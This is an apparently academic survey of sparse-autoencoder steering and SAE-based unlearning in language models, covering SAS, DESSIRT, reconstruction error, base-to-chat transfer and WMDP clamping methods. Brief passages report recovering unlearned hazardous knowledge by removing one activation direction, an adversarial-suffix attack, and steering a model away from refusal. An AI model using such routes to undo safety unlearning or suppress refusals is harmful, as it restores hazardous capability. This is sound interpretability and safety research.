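For a TopK SAE, counting active latents after re-encoding is no use, because the encoder always keeps the k largest. A strong edit can push latents that described the rest of the text out of the top k without changing the count, so one has to check which latents are active.

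### Sparse Activation Steering

Bayat, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Large Language Model Activations in Sparse Spaces*, tried to change many latents at once while keeping the edited code within the SAE's range. Mayne and colleagues had already shown that one can't simply pass a dense steering vector through an SAE. Such a vector is not an activation, so it lies outside the data the SAE was trained on, and it can have negative components along decoder directions, which a code without negative values cannot represent. Bayat and colleagues therefore compute the steering vector directly from SAE codes, a method they call Sparse Activation Steering (SAS).

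SAS starts with pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair contain the same question with two answers, A and B. One prompt ends with the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour, for example flattering the user, and the other ends with the letter of the opposite answer. The SAE encodes the model's activations on both prompts.

SAS then computes the share of positive prompts on which each latent is active. If that share is at least a threshold τ, often 0.7, the latent's entry in a vector v⁺ is its average value over the prompts where it is active. Otherwise the entry is zero. SAS builds a vector v⁻ from the negative prompts in the same way.

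The method zeroes latents that appear in both vectors, since they probably reflect the question format or the answer letters. The steering vector, v = v⁺ − v⁻, has positive entries for latents typical of the behaviour and negative entries for latents typical of its opposite.

During generation, SAS adds λv to the code of each token and applies the SAE's activation function σ a second time:

z' = σ(z + λv).

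It decodes z' and adds the original reconstruction error back. A negative λ steers away from the behaviour.

An invented example shows what the second σ does. All thresholds are 1, and λ is 1.

| Latent | Value before | Entry in v | After the addition | After σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | +4 | 4 | 4 |
| Q | 3 | +2 | 5 | 5 |
| R | 6 | −4 | 2 | 2 |
| S | 4.5 | −4 | 0.5 | 0 |
| T | 0 | −4 | −4 | 0 |

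Latent T was inactive, and σ keeps it from going below zero. A negative entry therefore takes effect only where its latent is active, as if it were gated. A positive entry can also activate an inactive latent, as SAS does with latent P.

With a JumpReLU SAE and λ of 1 or more, SAS switches on every silent latent with a positive entry. The entry is an average of values that all exceeded the latent's threshold, so it also exceeds the threshold, and σ does not zero it. The total number of active latents rises or falls depending on whether SAS switches on more latents than it silences.

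| Edit | Number of non-zero latents | Values within the SAE's range | Code after re-encoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ungated clamp to a positive value | One more wherever the latent was silent | Yes for JumpReLU if above the threshold; no for TopK if the latent was silent | Can gain and lose latents |
| Gated clamp to a negative value | Same | No | Same where the latent was silent; otherwise can gain and lose latents |
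| SAS | Can rise or fall | Yes | Can gain and lose latents |

Without the second σ, z' − z would equal λv on every token, and SAS would simply add the fixed vector λW_dec v to the residual stream. Once v has been computed, only the second σ distinguishes SAS from ordinary vector steering. The ablations that Bayat and colleagues describe do not isolate its effect. Removing the error correction made the results fluctuate, mostly in early layers. Using only one half of v weakened the steering. Keeping the shared latents made little difference because the subtraction nearly cancels them. The result for half of v shows that lowering the opposing latents helps, but lowering them without the second σ might have helped as much.

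The main experiments used instruction-tuned Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters and covered seven behaviours, including refusal, sycophancy and hallucination. On held-out multiple-choice questions, SAS made the model more likely to choose the target answer, and raising λ from 1 to 2 strengthened the effect. A τ of 0.7 generally worked better than 0.9, and a τ of 1, which keeps only latents active on every prompt, worked worse than lower values. Steering was more effective with SAEs that had a higher L0. For free-text answers, GPT-4o scored the behaviour from 0 to 9, and the score generally rose with λ.

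Widening the SAE from 16,000 to a million latents reduced the number of latents in v, especially at a τ of 0.9, and steering towards the behaviour still worked about as well. Bayat and colleagues see this as evidence that wider SAEs separate concepts better. Sparsity here refers to the number of non-zero entries in v, which differs from all three meanings above.

They also measured how SAS affects two standard benchmarks. MMLU covers 57 subjects, and TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Strengths of 1 and 2 in either direction had little negative effect, but extreme strengths lowered the scores on both. Steering towards refusal or away from hallucination improved the TruthfulQA score.

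Less expectedly, steering towards a preference for immediate rewards improved MMLU scores in some cases. The researchers converted the MMLU questions to a choice between A and B, the same format they used to derive the vectors, and measured the probability of the correct letter. Some of the improvement may therefore reflect a change in how the model picks letters rather than in its knowledge. This measure also can't show whether steering damages longer text.

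A further experiment combined two edits and found that they could interfere with each other even though their latents were separate in the code. The questions offered a small reward now or a larger one later, with either Alice or Bob. Without steering, the model gave the Alice options 86.5% of the probability. Steering towards immediate rewards raised their probability by 34.6 percentage points and lowered Alice's by 7.5. When the researchers also raised two latents for men and lowered three for women, immediate rewards gained 33.0 points and Alice lost 24.3, so the two edits seemed nearly independent. After they added latents for the names "Alice" and "Bob", immediate rewards gained 44.1 points when they steered towards Bob and 22.3 when they steered towards Alice.

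### Designing an edit by its predicted effect on the code

One can choose an edit by its likely effect on the re-encoded code, instead of editing latents and hoping that the code stays reasonable. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (Morise, 2026) does this with a method called DESSIRT. DESSIRT records each latent's firing probability, which is how often the latent is active on a dataset. It aims to find a vector that moves the firing probabilities of ordinary activations towards those of a target dataset.

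DESSIRT measures the difference between two datasets by the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For a latent with firing probabilities p and q, this is

j = H((p + q)/2) − H(p)/2 − H(q)/2,

where H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability p. With logarithms to base 2, j is 0 if the probabilities are equal and 1 if the latent is always active on one dataset and never on the other. For probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1 it is about 0.15. The total divergence is the sum over all latents.

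The steering vector v is a weighted sum of decoder directions. To predict its effect, DESSIRT runs v through the encoder weights. For a small edit, the firing probability of latent i changes by approximately

β p_i (1 − p_i) (w_i · v),

where β is a constant. The product w_i · v is the same overlap that activated the neighbour in the example above, so the prediction includes latents that the editor never meant to change.

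An algorithm then adds latents to v one at a time. At each step it picks the latent that would most reduce the predicted divergence from the target, skipping any latent predicted to cause divergence from more general text above a set limit. The finished vector is fixed, and no gate restricts it to particular tokens.

The factor p_i (1 − p_i) is 0.25 for a latent that is active half the time and about 0.001 for one active on a thousandth of tokens. It is zero for a latent that was never active in the data, whatever the size of the edit. The prediction is therefore least useful for large edits that switch on rare latents. Summing over latents separately also ignores which latents occur together. Two sets of activations can have identical firing probabilities but quite different combinations of active latents, and this was the difference that mattered in GPT-2.

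Morise tested DESSIRT by steering a model to generate one of seven kinds of question about a debate topic, such as questions about causes, evidence or alternatives. The prompt did not mention which kind to ask. A language model judged 200 outputs for each kind. On Gemma 2 9B, steered at layer 31, DESSIRT produced the intended kind in 95% of cases on average, compared with 82% for naming the kind in the prompt and 88% for a simpler method that picks latents by the difference in their values between datasets.

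About three quarters of DESSIRT's lead over the simpler method came from questions about scope, and DESSIRT did slightly worse on one of the other six kinds of question. Each score is also the best result across many strengths and two budgets, among those that met a minimum for fluency and form. Reporting the best result favors whichever method has more settings to try.

Morise also examined what happens to the codes after an edit. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, he added the vector to one token at layer 16 and encoded the activations at layers 16, 20, 24, 28 and 31 with a separate SAE for each. At every layer, the codes' divergence from those of the target text fell and then rose as the strength increased. The strength that minimized it was similar across layers.

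The edit left hardly any trace at layer 16 on the following token, and Morise concludes that steering needs to act on every token. If so, a gate that opens only occasionally would achieve little. But layer 16 was a poor place to measure this, because the edit comes after that layer has finished its work on the first token and can reach it on the next token only by changing which word the model writes. Later layers can still attend to the edited activation, so measurements there would show whether a few gated edits carry over to the rest of the text.

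## Keeping or discarding the reconstruction error

The formulas so far add the reconstruction error back, but some researchers leave that step out. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026), which compares ways to obtain steering vectors, describes a common procedure that amplifies a latent, decodes the edited code and replaces the activation with the result. Its experiments instead use the latent's decoder direction as an ordinary steering vector, because replacing the activation could introduce reconstruction error.

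### What happens when nobody edits anything

Substituting the decoded code gives

x' = x̂ + (z'_i − z_i) d_i = x − e + (z'_i − z_i) d_i,

which is the result of the error-preserving edit minus e. If z'_i equals z_i, so that there is no edit at all, the error-preserving version returns x exactly. Substitution returns x̂, so the model already behaves differently before anyone has changed a latent.

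The main appeal of a gate is that text without the concept passes through unchanged. Substituting the SAE's reconstruction for the original activation undermines this, because every token loses its reconstruction error, including tokens where the gate is closed. To leave those tokens unchanged, a closed gate must bypass the whole SAE and keep the original activation.

Discarding the reconstruction error e can easily move the activation further than the edit does. Researchers often describe an SAE by its fraction of variance unexplained, which is the average squared length of e divided by the average squared length of the centred activation (the activation minus its mean). If the centred activation has length 100 and the SAE leaves 10% of the variance unexplained, the squared length of e is 0.1 × 100² = 1,000, so e has a length of about 32. An edit that raises a latent by 8 moves the activation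 a quarter as far. If the edit and e are perpendicular, the total displacement is √(1,000 + 64), or about 33, and nearly all of it comes from discarding e.

Improving the SAE shrinks the error slowly, because the error's length scales with the square root of the unexplained variance. With 2.5% of the variance unexplained, e still has a length of about 16, twice that of the edit. Anyone who uses substitution should therefore compare the edited model with one that receives the unedited reconstruction, as well as with the original model. Otherwise they may credit the latent with effects of the missing error.

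### How much the substitution changes predictions

The size of a reconstruction error doesn't determine how much it affects the model's output, because later layers respond more to some directions than to others. In March 2024, Gurnee replaced residual-stream activations in GPT-2 small with either their SAE reconstructions or random points at the same distance from the original activations. The KL divergence from the model's original next-token probabilities was 2.2 to 4.5 times as large with the reconstructions as with the random points, depending on the layer. The gap remained when he replaced the activation at only one token, so errors accumulating over many tokens could not explain it.

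Gurnee called these errors pathological. SAE training penalizes an error only by its length, and the remaining errors seemed to lie in directions the model was unusually sensitive to.

Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, argued that the random points made a poor comparison because real activations vary much more along some directions than others, while Gurnee's random displacements were equally likely to point in any direction. They confirmed his result, then tried two more realistic displacements of the same length. One was the difference between two points sampled from a distribution with the mean and covariance of real activations. The other was the difference between two real activations from elsewhere in the data.

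With these displacements, the average divergence was generally much closer to that of the SAE reconstructions. It was nearly the same at layer 6, but the match varied considerably between layers. Unlike earlier baselines, neither displacement subtracts the original activation. Lee and Heimersheim found that this subtraction alone increased the effect. Their correction also weakens the earlier finding behind the GPT-2 experiments with artificial activations, because the difference between real and covariance-matched displacements almost disappeared.

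So the reconstruction error is probably not unusually harmful for its length, at least in GPT-2 small. But discarding it is still a problem for someone who wants to edit only one latent, because doing so changes the model's predictions about as much as an equally long step in the direction between the activations of two unrelated texts.

Discarding the reconstruction error also worsens predictions in newer models. In *ScopeSAE*, Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026) replaced the layer 11 activations of Llama 3.2 1B Instruct with reconstructions from an ordinary TopK SAE with k = 64. Cross-entropy, the average negative log-probability of the actual next token, rose by 0.10, so the model gave that token about 10% less probability on geometric average.

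For each token, the researchers' own SAE, ScopeSAE, picks the layer whose activation matters most to the prediction and replaces that activation with a reconstruction. Oddly, this lowered cross-entropy by 0.20, so the model predicted text better without the reconstruction error. Cross-entropy fell even when the researchers chose the layer using the model's own top prediction instead of the true next token.

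To find out why, Zeng and colleagues split the error into parts parallel and perpendicular to the gradient of the prediction. Adding back the parallel part lowered cross-entropy by a further 0.11, while adding back the perpendicular part raised it by 0.33. Much of what the SAE had left out apparently made the prediction worse.

Although ScopeSAE improved the model's predictions, it also moved them further from the original ones than the TopK SAE did. The KL divergence from the original predictions, on the paper's scale, was 495 for ScopeSAE and 109 for the TopK SAE. Fine-tuning ScopeSAE's decoder to match the original predictions reduced the divergence to 98 but eliminated the improvement, leaving cross-entropy 0.07 above that of the original model. For an editor who wants to change only one concept, divergence is the better measure, and by that measure the apparent improvement is a large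 side effect.

The SAE with the smallest reconstruction error is not necessarily the safest one to substitute, either. *ReSAE* (2026) removes the part of each activation that a linear prediction accounts for and trains the SAE on the rest. In Pythia 1.4B, the resulting SAEs explained less variance than standard ones but preserved the model's cross-entropy better when their reconstructions replaced activations at several layers at once. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that, at a fixed sparsity, some part of the activation must be reconstructed imperfectly. Two SAEs with equal error can therefore differ in which properties a linear classifier can still read from the reconstruction.

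The reconstruction error is also a poor predictor of how edits combine. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) compares how well the effects of single latents predict the joint effect of several across six SAEs at one site in Gemma 3 1B. Across three tasks, the correlations between unexplained variance and two measures of failure ranged from −0.11 to 0.03.

In the SAS experiments of Bayat and colleagues, keeping the reconstruction error made steering more consistent across layers, particularly in the early layers, where they note that high-level concepts have not fully formed. Keeping the error may also matter more in early layers because the damage from substituting the reconstruction there has more layers in which to grow.

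For most of their experiments, they chose the SAEs with the highest L0 available, which tend to have smaller errors. Discarding the error might do more harm with the sparser SAEs that many others use.

### What the error contains

The error e appears to contain a good deal that the model uses, so keeping it is more than a precaution. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied the errors of several hundred SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. For each SAE, they fitted a linear map that predicts e from the activation x and tested it on held-out activations. The map explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in e, typically about half.

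One would expect part of the error e to be predictable from x if the SAE lacked latents for some concepts. When a concept has its own direction but no latent represents it, its whole contribution to x stays in e. A linear map can compute the concept's strength from x and multiply the direction by it, which gives that part of e.

Shrinkage is another source of predictable error. The Gemma Scope reconstructions were about 10% shorter than the original activations, so part of each activation remained in the error even where the SAE had the right latents. Shrinkage can't be the whole explanation, because the predicted error would then point the same way as x, with a cosine close to 1, and Engels and colleagues found a cosine of around 0.5.

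The remainder, which they call nonlinear error, seems to be different. They took one SAE whose error was split about evenly between the two types and trained a new SAE on each half. The SAE trained on the nonlinear half left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the other, and its latents scored about five percentage points lower on interpretability. The differences are modest, but they suggest that the nonlinear half contains fewer concepts that an SAE could still learn.

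Both the linear and nonlinear parts of the error affect the model, since adding either one to the reconstruction recovered lost cross-entropy roughly in proportion to its size. A wider SAE won't eliminate the error, because in the middle layers, at a fixed L0, the nonlinear part stayed about constant over the whole range of widths and only the linear part shrank. A slower search for the best active latents on each token cut the unexplained variance by 3 to 5% but barely changed the nonlinear part.

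The reconstruction error e also depends on the SAE's training data. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) compares SAEs trained on clinical text with the general Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2 9B. The clinical SAEs left a smaller error with less linear structure. The general SAEs presumably lack latents for many specialist medical concepts, which then end up in e. Some specialist knowledge may therefore be impossible to suppress by editing a general SAE's latents.

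### What survives when one suppresses a latent

An error-preserving edit keeps everything in e, including any part of the concept that the edit is meant to remove. Suppose a concept is present with strength 10 along the decoder direction d_i, but its latent has a value of only 7, so the other 3 units are in the error. Ablating the latent removes 7 units and leaves 3, which later layers can still respond to.

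| Edit | What remains of the concept | What happens to the rest of the error |
|---|---|---|
| Ablate and keep e | 3 | Stays |
| Ablate and discard e | 0 | Disappears |
| Clamp to −3 and keep e | 0 | Stays |
| Remove the whole component of x along d_i | 0 | Loses only its component along d_i |

Discarding e removes the concept completely here, but it also removes whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct of every other concept. The negative clamp is more selective, but the editor has to know how much of the concept the latent missed, which can vary between tokens. If the editor guesses −20, the activation ends up pointing 17 units backwards along d_i. Removing the component of x along d_i requires neither the encoder nor a guess, but it also removes whatever other latents contribute in that direction, even on tokens where the concept is absent.

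The size of such a remainder is hard to estimate in practice because nobody knows the true strength of a concept in a real model. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect one. It derives what an optimal SAE would recover from concepts that share dimensions, and finds that the concepts that share most are shrunk most. In one example, three concepts with strengths 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8 are recovered as 0.5, 0.2 and 0. Ablating the second latent would remove only a fifth of its concept. The third latent is inactive on this input, so a gated edit would do nothing, even though its concept is the second strongest of the three.

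Refusal in chat models seems to be an example of a concept without a good latent. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* studies a known direction that controls whether Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat refuses a request. SAEs trained for this model on web text could not reconstruct the direction from a few interpretable latents. The latent most closely related to refusal matched it only coarsely and steered the model less well than the direction itself. The concept was either missing from the SAE or spread over many latents, and in both cases suppressing a single latent would leave most of it in place. The researchers propose training the SAE on chat data as a remedy.

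Another objection to keeping e is that it belongs to the old activation. In the example above, a text that lacked the concept would have neither the 7 units in the latent nor the 3 in the error. After the ablation, the model receives a code without the concept together with an error from a text that contained it. Strengthening creates a similar mismatch. If the latent always captures 70% of the concept, a latent value of 14 normally comes with 6 units in the error, but clamping the latent from 7 to 14 leaves only 3.

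Engels and colleagues show that a substantial part of the error changes systematically with the activation, which gives this objection some support. Discarding e doesn't resolve it, because that sets the error to zero, and the error is practically never zero on ordinary text. A better answer might be to predict how the error should change with the edit, for example with a linear map like theirs, although this would leave the nonlinear part unchanged. The objection also applies to adding a dense steering vector, which likewise leaves the rest of the activation unchanged.

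### SAEs from base models in chat models

People usually want to steer chat models, but many public SAEs were trained on the base versions of those models. Bayat and colleagues, for instance, applied SAEs trained on the base Gemma 2 models to the instruction-tuned ones. They expected little extra error, partly because the Gemma Scope report had found that its SAEs transfer well.

Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, measured the increase in reconstruction error in six models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, at three depths each. They trained TopK SAEs on the base models and ordinary text. Switching to chat data raised the unexplained variance by about 5%, and switching to the chat model's activations added another 2 to 3%. If these are percentage points, an SAE that normally leaves 10% of the variance unexplained would leave 17 or 18%. The error in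 the example at the start of this section would then grow from about 32 to 42. The error hardly increased in the Qwen models, which Galichin and colleagues attribute to the large amount of conversation in those models' original training data.

An earlier study, *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024), found that an SAE trained on a base model can preserve the chat model's predictions better than its activations. In the chat version of Mistral 7B, cross-entropy was 1.70 without an SAE, 1.78 when reconstructions from the chat model's SAE replaced the activations, and 1.80 with reconstructions from the base model's SAE. The chat model's SAE explained 69% of the variance in the activations, and the base model's explained 61%. With 39% unexplained, an activation of centred length 100 has a reconstruction error of length 62, nearly eight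 times as long as an edit of length 8.

Those figures exclude fewer than 1% of tokens, mostly start-of-text markers and line breaks, whose activations have extremely large norms. The SAEs reconstructed these activations very badly in the other model, and the errors spread. Training the base SAE on another 5 million tokens of chat-model activations fixed this, whereas training an SAE from scratch takes 800 million tokens.

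Transfer failed completely for the first-generation Gemma 2B, whose chat version has weights unusually far from those of the base model. *Do sparse autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?* also reports a marked loss for Gemma 2B and a tolerable one for Mistral 7B. It adds that some latents may transfer even when the SAE as a whole does badly, so it is worth checking the latent one means to edit.

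Training an SAE on the chat model doesn't guarantee a small reconstruction error. *Breaking the Block* (Li, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of training SAEs for instruction-tuned models. The usual method joins unrelated documents and cuts them into blocks of equal length. Feeding in each conversation separately, in the model's own chat format, reduced a log-scaled measure of reconstruction error from 5.20 to 0.65. All the SAEs were trained on only about 41 million tokens, so longer training might narrow the gap.

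Substitution puts any mismatch between the SAE and the model into the activation. The error-preserving edit avoids this because adding e back restores whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct. But this protects only the unedited part of the activation. The size of the edit, and the gate if there is one, still depend on the encoder, which may return different latents for the same text after the model is fine-tuned. Galichin and colleagues looked at tokens on which the base and chat activations differed clearly, about 13 to 17% of the total. On each such token, only 10 to 50% of the latents active in either model were active in both.

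The very long activations are especially risky for a gate because, as Kissane and colleagues found, they also increase the number of active latents. A gate may therefore open on a start-of-text marker that has nothing to do with the concept. Excluding such tokens from the edit is a simple precaution.

*Beyond Interpretability* (2025) goes further and uses the reconstruction error to decide whether to edit at all. Its method steers CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and skips any image for which the SAE leaves too much variance unexplained. This avoids steering on inputs that the SAE describes badly, but it also skips some images that would have benefited from steering.

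## Suppressing knowledge by clamping latents when they fire

Much of the evidence on gated edits comes from unlearning, which aims to remove particular knowledge from a trained model and keep the rest. Retraining the model without the unwanted data would do this properly but is too expensive for large models, so researchers use approximations, most of which fine-tune the weights. With an SAE, one can instead find the latents that are active on the unwanted topic and lower their activations while the model runs.

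### The task and the 24 answer orders

An unlearning experiment uses forget data, which contains the knowledge to remove, and retain data, which represents everything the model should keep. Most SAE studies take their forget data and test questions from WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a benchmark on hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Its biology part, WMDP-Bio, has 1,273 multiple-choice questions with four options each. The retain data is usually WikiText, which consists of high-quality Wikipedia articles. A successful edit lowers accuracy on WMDP-Bio without changing accuracy on unrelated MMLU subjects.

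A model can answer a multiple-choice question correctly without knowing the answer. In *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) found that the chat version of Gemma 2B answered 560 of the 1,273 questions correctly (44%), while guessing would give about 25%. They therefore put the options of each question in all 24 possible orders and kept only the 172 questions that the model answered correctly every time. A model that always picks option A would fail this test because it would be right in only 6 of the 24 orders.

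The filter removes lucky guesses, but the model can still get some of the remaining questions right without knowing the biology. The longest option is correct in 42% of WMDP-Bio questions, and options such as "All of the above" are usually correct. For 39 of the 172 questions, the model chose the right option in all 24 orders of the options even when the prompt left out the question. The filter also fixes the unedited model's score at 100%, so any disturbance to the model can only lower it. A score of around 25% after an edit is no better than chance.

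### One latent and one question

Farrell and colleagues set a chosen latent to a fixed negative value, −c, wherever it is active. They first tried this on one latent in layer 9 of 18 in Gemma 2B, from an SAE with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 20. The latent was active on text about natural selection, mutation and adaptation. Its highest value was 10.88 on 176,000 tokens of WMDP-Bio text and 2.6 on the same number of tokens of ordinary web text.

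The test question was why captive bats carry less antibiotic resistance than bats living near people. The correct answer, A, was that human activity exerts selective pressure. The researchers lowered the clamped value step by step and recorded the probability of each option.

| Clamped value | Answer to the question | Effect on other text |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ablation) | A, with probability above 0.99 | None noticeable |
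| −5 | Almost unchanged | Very small |
| −10 to −15 | A becomes less likely and C more likely | Very small |
| −18 to −20 | C, with probability above 0.99 | Very small |
| −20 to −200 | About the same as at −20 | Loss on web text grows by orders of magnitude but stays low; MMLU accuracy holds up to −30 |

Clamping to values between about −20 and −30 therefore flipped the answer without hurting performance on unrelated questions. When the researchers clamped randomly chosen latents that were also active on the prompt, some had no effect on the answer and others changed it but had large side effects. Only latents related to biology changed the answer without large side effects.

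It is less clear what the model lost. The latent was active mainly on the text of option A, the correct answer, so the gated clamp mainly edited those tokens. This may have made the option seem less relevant to the question without changing the model's knowledge of bats. The clamp also changed the answer in 19 of the 24 orderings of the options, which fits this reading because the edit moves with the option's text. For other latents and questions, clamping changed the answer in anywhere from 2 to 24 orderings.

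### Several latents, RMU and random directions

One latent covers only a few questions, so Farrell and colleagues also clamped 10, 20 or 50 at a time. To choose them, they discarded latents that were active on more than a set share of the retain data (for example, 1% of tokens), then took those most often active on the forget data. They ran this in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B with a Gemma Scope SAE at layer 3. Ten latents worked best, judged by the added loss on web text. They also tried multiplying the latents by a negative constant, but clamping them to a fixed negative value produced similar unlearning with fewer side effects.

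Farrell and colleagues compared the clamp with Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), a fine-tuning method from the team behind WMDP. RMU trains the model so that its activations on forget text change direction and grow in length, while those on retain text stay close to the original. Both methods could lower WMDP-Bio accuracy by similar amounts. The clamp reduced accuracy on unrelated MMLU questions more than RMU did, but it increased loss on web text less. They concluded that SAEs or the interventions would have to improve before they could compete with fine-tuning.

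RMU may not remove knowledge either. After RMU, the older Gemma model answered "A" on 62% of questions, compared with 25% before. Arditi and Chughtai, cited by Farrell and colleagues, recovered a significant part of the lost knowledge by removing a single direction from the activations of RMU models. They suggested that RMU works partly by detecting hazardous prompts and overwriting the residual stream with a large vector.

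A negative clamp could work the same way. The encoder would detect the topic, and the large vector would disrupt the model's later computation almost regardless of its direction. To test this, Farrell and colleagues paired each original latent with a random one and, whenever the original was active, clamped the random latent to a large negative value, −c, instead. This control edits the same tokens by nearly the same amount, since the random latent is usually inactive and moves by c, while the original would move by c plus its value.

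In Gemma 2 2B, using random directions removed much less knowledge and increased loss more, so the direction mattered. In the older Gemma 2B, random directions worked as well as the real ones. The two experiments also differed in layer, SAE and how the researchers picked the latents, so the models may not explain the different results. The control varies only the direction, not the gate, so it can't show whether editing only active latents helps.

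The gated clamp has since become a standard way to test SAEs. *SAEBench* (2025), which Farrell and Lau co-authored, tries many clamp settings for each SAE, discards those that lower MMLU accuracy below 0.99, and reports the lowest WMDP-Bio accuracy among the rest. *AbsTopK* (2025) uses the same test to compare its SAE design with others.

### A raised threshold and a second latent

In *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning*, a separate group (Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues, 2025) modified the clamp and obtained much better results. They used the base version of Gemma 2 2B and a Gemma Scope SAE at layer 7. They chose latents using harmless biology text as the retain data instead of WikiText, which should favor latents specific to the hazardous material over latents for biology in general.

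The method has two variants. "Clamp Prime" raises the gate's threshold slightly above zero, so very weak activations no longer trigger the edit. "Refusal Clamp" changes a different latent from the ones that trigger the edit. If any of ten chosen latents exceeds 0.05, it sets one other latent, which an automatic description associates with refusal, to −500.

| Method | WMDP-Bio accuracy | MMLU accuracy | Combined score |
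|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 58.60% | 57.10% | 0 |
| RMU | 31.50% | 58.34% | 0.8065 |
| Clamp Prime | 29.85% | 55.17% | 0.7964 |
| Refusal Clamp | 27.18% | 53.52% | 0.8226 |

These accuracies cover all 1,273 WMDP-Bio questions, without the 24-order filter, and 725 MMLU questions from four subjects. The combined score first computes how much of the model's above-chance accuracy survives,

R = (edited accuracy − 0.25) / (original accuracy − 0.25),

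with a ceiling of 1, and then multiplies R on MMLU by 1 − R on WMDP-Bio. RMU keeps all of its MMLU accuracy, while Refusal Clamp loses about 12% of the part above chance and makes up for it by forgetting slightly more. Someone who cares about side effects would probably still choose RMU. The comparison also tilts slightly towards the clamps, as Khoriaty and colleagues acknowledge, because RMU had only WikiText as its retain data and may have treated all biology as dangerous.

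Their reason for raising the threshold is puzzling. They report that latents are rarely exactly zero, and that at most 19% of them were ever zero in the dataset. Taken literally, this would mean that more than four fifths of the latents were active on every token. But they used a "canonical" Gemma Scope SAE with roughly 16,000 latents and an average L0 close to 100, so more than 99% of its latents should be zero on a typical token. They may have looked at pre-activations, or at each latent's average over many tokens, which is above zero if the latent was active even once.

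In a JumpReLU SAE, raising the gate to 0.05 has no effect on any latent whose learned threshold is already higher than that. The raised gate may not have been used for the Clamp Prime result at all, because the appendix lists that model's five edits under the plain "clamp" action, which applies to all values above zero, and not under the separate action for raised thresholds. If the list is right, Clamp Prime's result is in effect an independent test of the rule that Farrell and colleagues proposed, with different latents, a later layer and a value of −300. It confirms that the rule can bring WMDP-Bio accuracy close to chance while lowering MMLU accuracy by about two percentage points.

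Refusal Clamp is also odd, because it sets the refusal latent to a negative value, which pushes the model away from refusing if the latent's description is correct. The edited model evidently doesn't respond to hazardous questions with polite refusals. When Khoriaty and colleagues attacked it with an adversarial suffix on one question, it produced gibberish, as did the RMU model. The edited direction has no obvious connection to biology, so this variant resembles the random-direction control, which did poorly in Gemma 2 2B. But the clamps in the comparison with RMU went no further than −100, and at −500 almost any direction might be disruptive enough.

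### Dynamic SAE Guardrails

When the choice to clamp is made separately for each token, clamping is also triggered by words that appear in both hazardous and harmless texts, such as the name of an epidemic in a history question. *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning* (Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues, 2025) presents Dynamic SAE Guardrails (DSG), a method that bases the choice on the whole input instead. DSG has four steps.

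To choose which latents to clamp, DSG averages z_j² for each latent j over all tokens of the forget data, and separately over all tokens of the retain data. It keeps the latents in the top 5% by the ratio of forget average to retain average, which leaves about 820 of the SAE's roughly 16,000. From these it takes the 20 with the highest forget average.

**Measuring an input.** For an input x of T tokens, DSG computes

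ρ(x) = (number of tokens on which at least one chosen latent is active) / T.

The threshold τ is the 95th percentile of ρ across all texts in the retain data, so about 5% of those texts have a ρ above it.

**Clamping.** If ρ(x) > τ, DSG sets the chosen latents to −c. Otherwise it changes nothing.

After flagging an input, the published algorithm clamps every chosen latent on every token, even where the latent is inactive. With c = 20, the value of a single latent changes as follows.

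| Value before the edit | Clamp only if active | DSG, input flagged | DSG, input not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −20 | 0 |
| 3 | −23 | −23 | 0 |
| 6 | −26 | −26 | 0 |

DSG therefore uses active latents to decide whether to edit an input, but once it flags an input, it clamps the selected latents on every token, whether or not they are active. The best setting on WMDP-Bio had 20 latents and c = 500. On a token where all 20 are inactive, the activation moves by −500 times the sum of their decoder directions. If those directions are perpendicular, this step has length 500 × √20, or about 2,240. Active latents lengthen the step by their values, which are presumably small next to 500, so DSG comes close to subtracting the same vector from every token's activation in a flagged input.

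Muhamed and colleagues justify the squared values with a simplified model in which the output shifts in proportion to the change in a latent, with Gaussian noise. Ablating the latent then changes the output by a KL divergence proportional to z_j². The constant of proportionality differs between latents, so z_j² cannot rank them by influence, but the constant cancels in the ratio of forget to retain data. They note that for a clamp to −c, the relevant quantity is (z_j + c)². With c = 500, this is 250,000 for an inactive latent and 260,100 for one at 10. Under their model, then, a latent's activation hardly changes the clamp's effect, and the scores are mainly a way to find good detectors.

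They tested DSG on the chat version of Gemma 2 2B with an SAE at layer 3, using only questions that passed the 24-order filter (522 for biology and 275 for cybersecurity). For each method, they report the setting with the lowest WMDP accuracy among those that kept at least 99% of MMLU accuracy.

| Method | WMDP-Bio | MMLU, biology test | WMDP-Cyber | MMLU, cybersecurity test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
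| RMU | 50.00% | 99.47% | 88.00% | 99.19% |
| Clamp of Farrell and colleagues | 59.22% | 99.03% | 52.73% | 99.19% |
| DSG | 29.64% | 99.34% | 26.74% | 99.73% |

DSG brought accuracy close to chance on both subjects. Its lead doesn't seem to come from a larger search, because the listed settings allow 48 combinations for DSG, 150 for the older clamp and 280 for RMU. The older clamp could also remove most of the knowledge at values beyond −100, but MMLU accuracy then fell below the limit. DSG's gate on whole inputs leaves most MMLU questions unedited, so DSG can edit the inputs it flags much more strongly.

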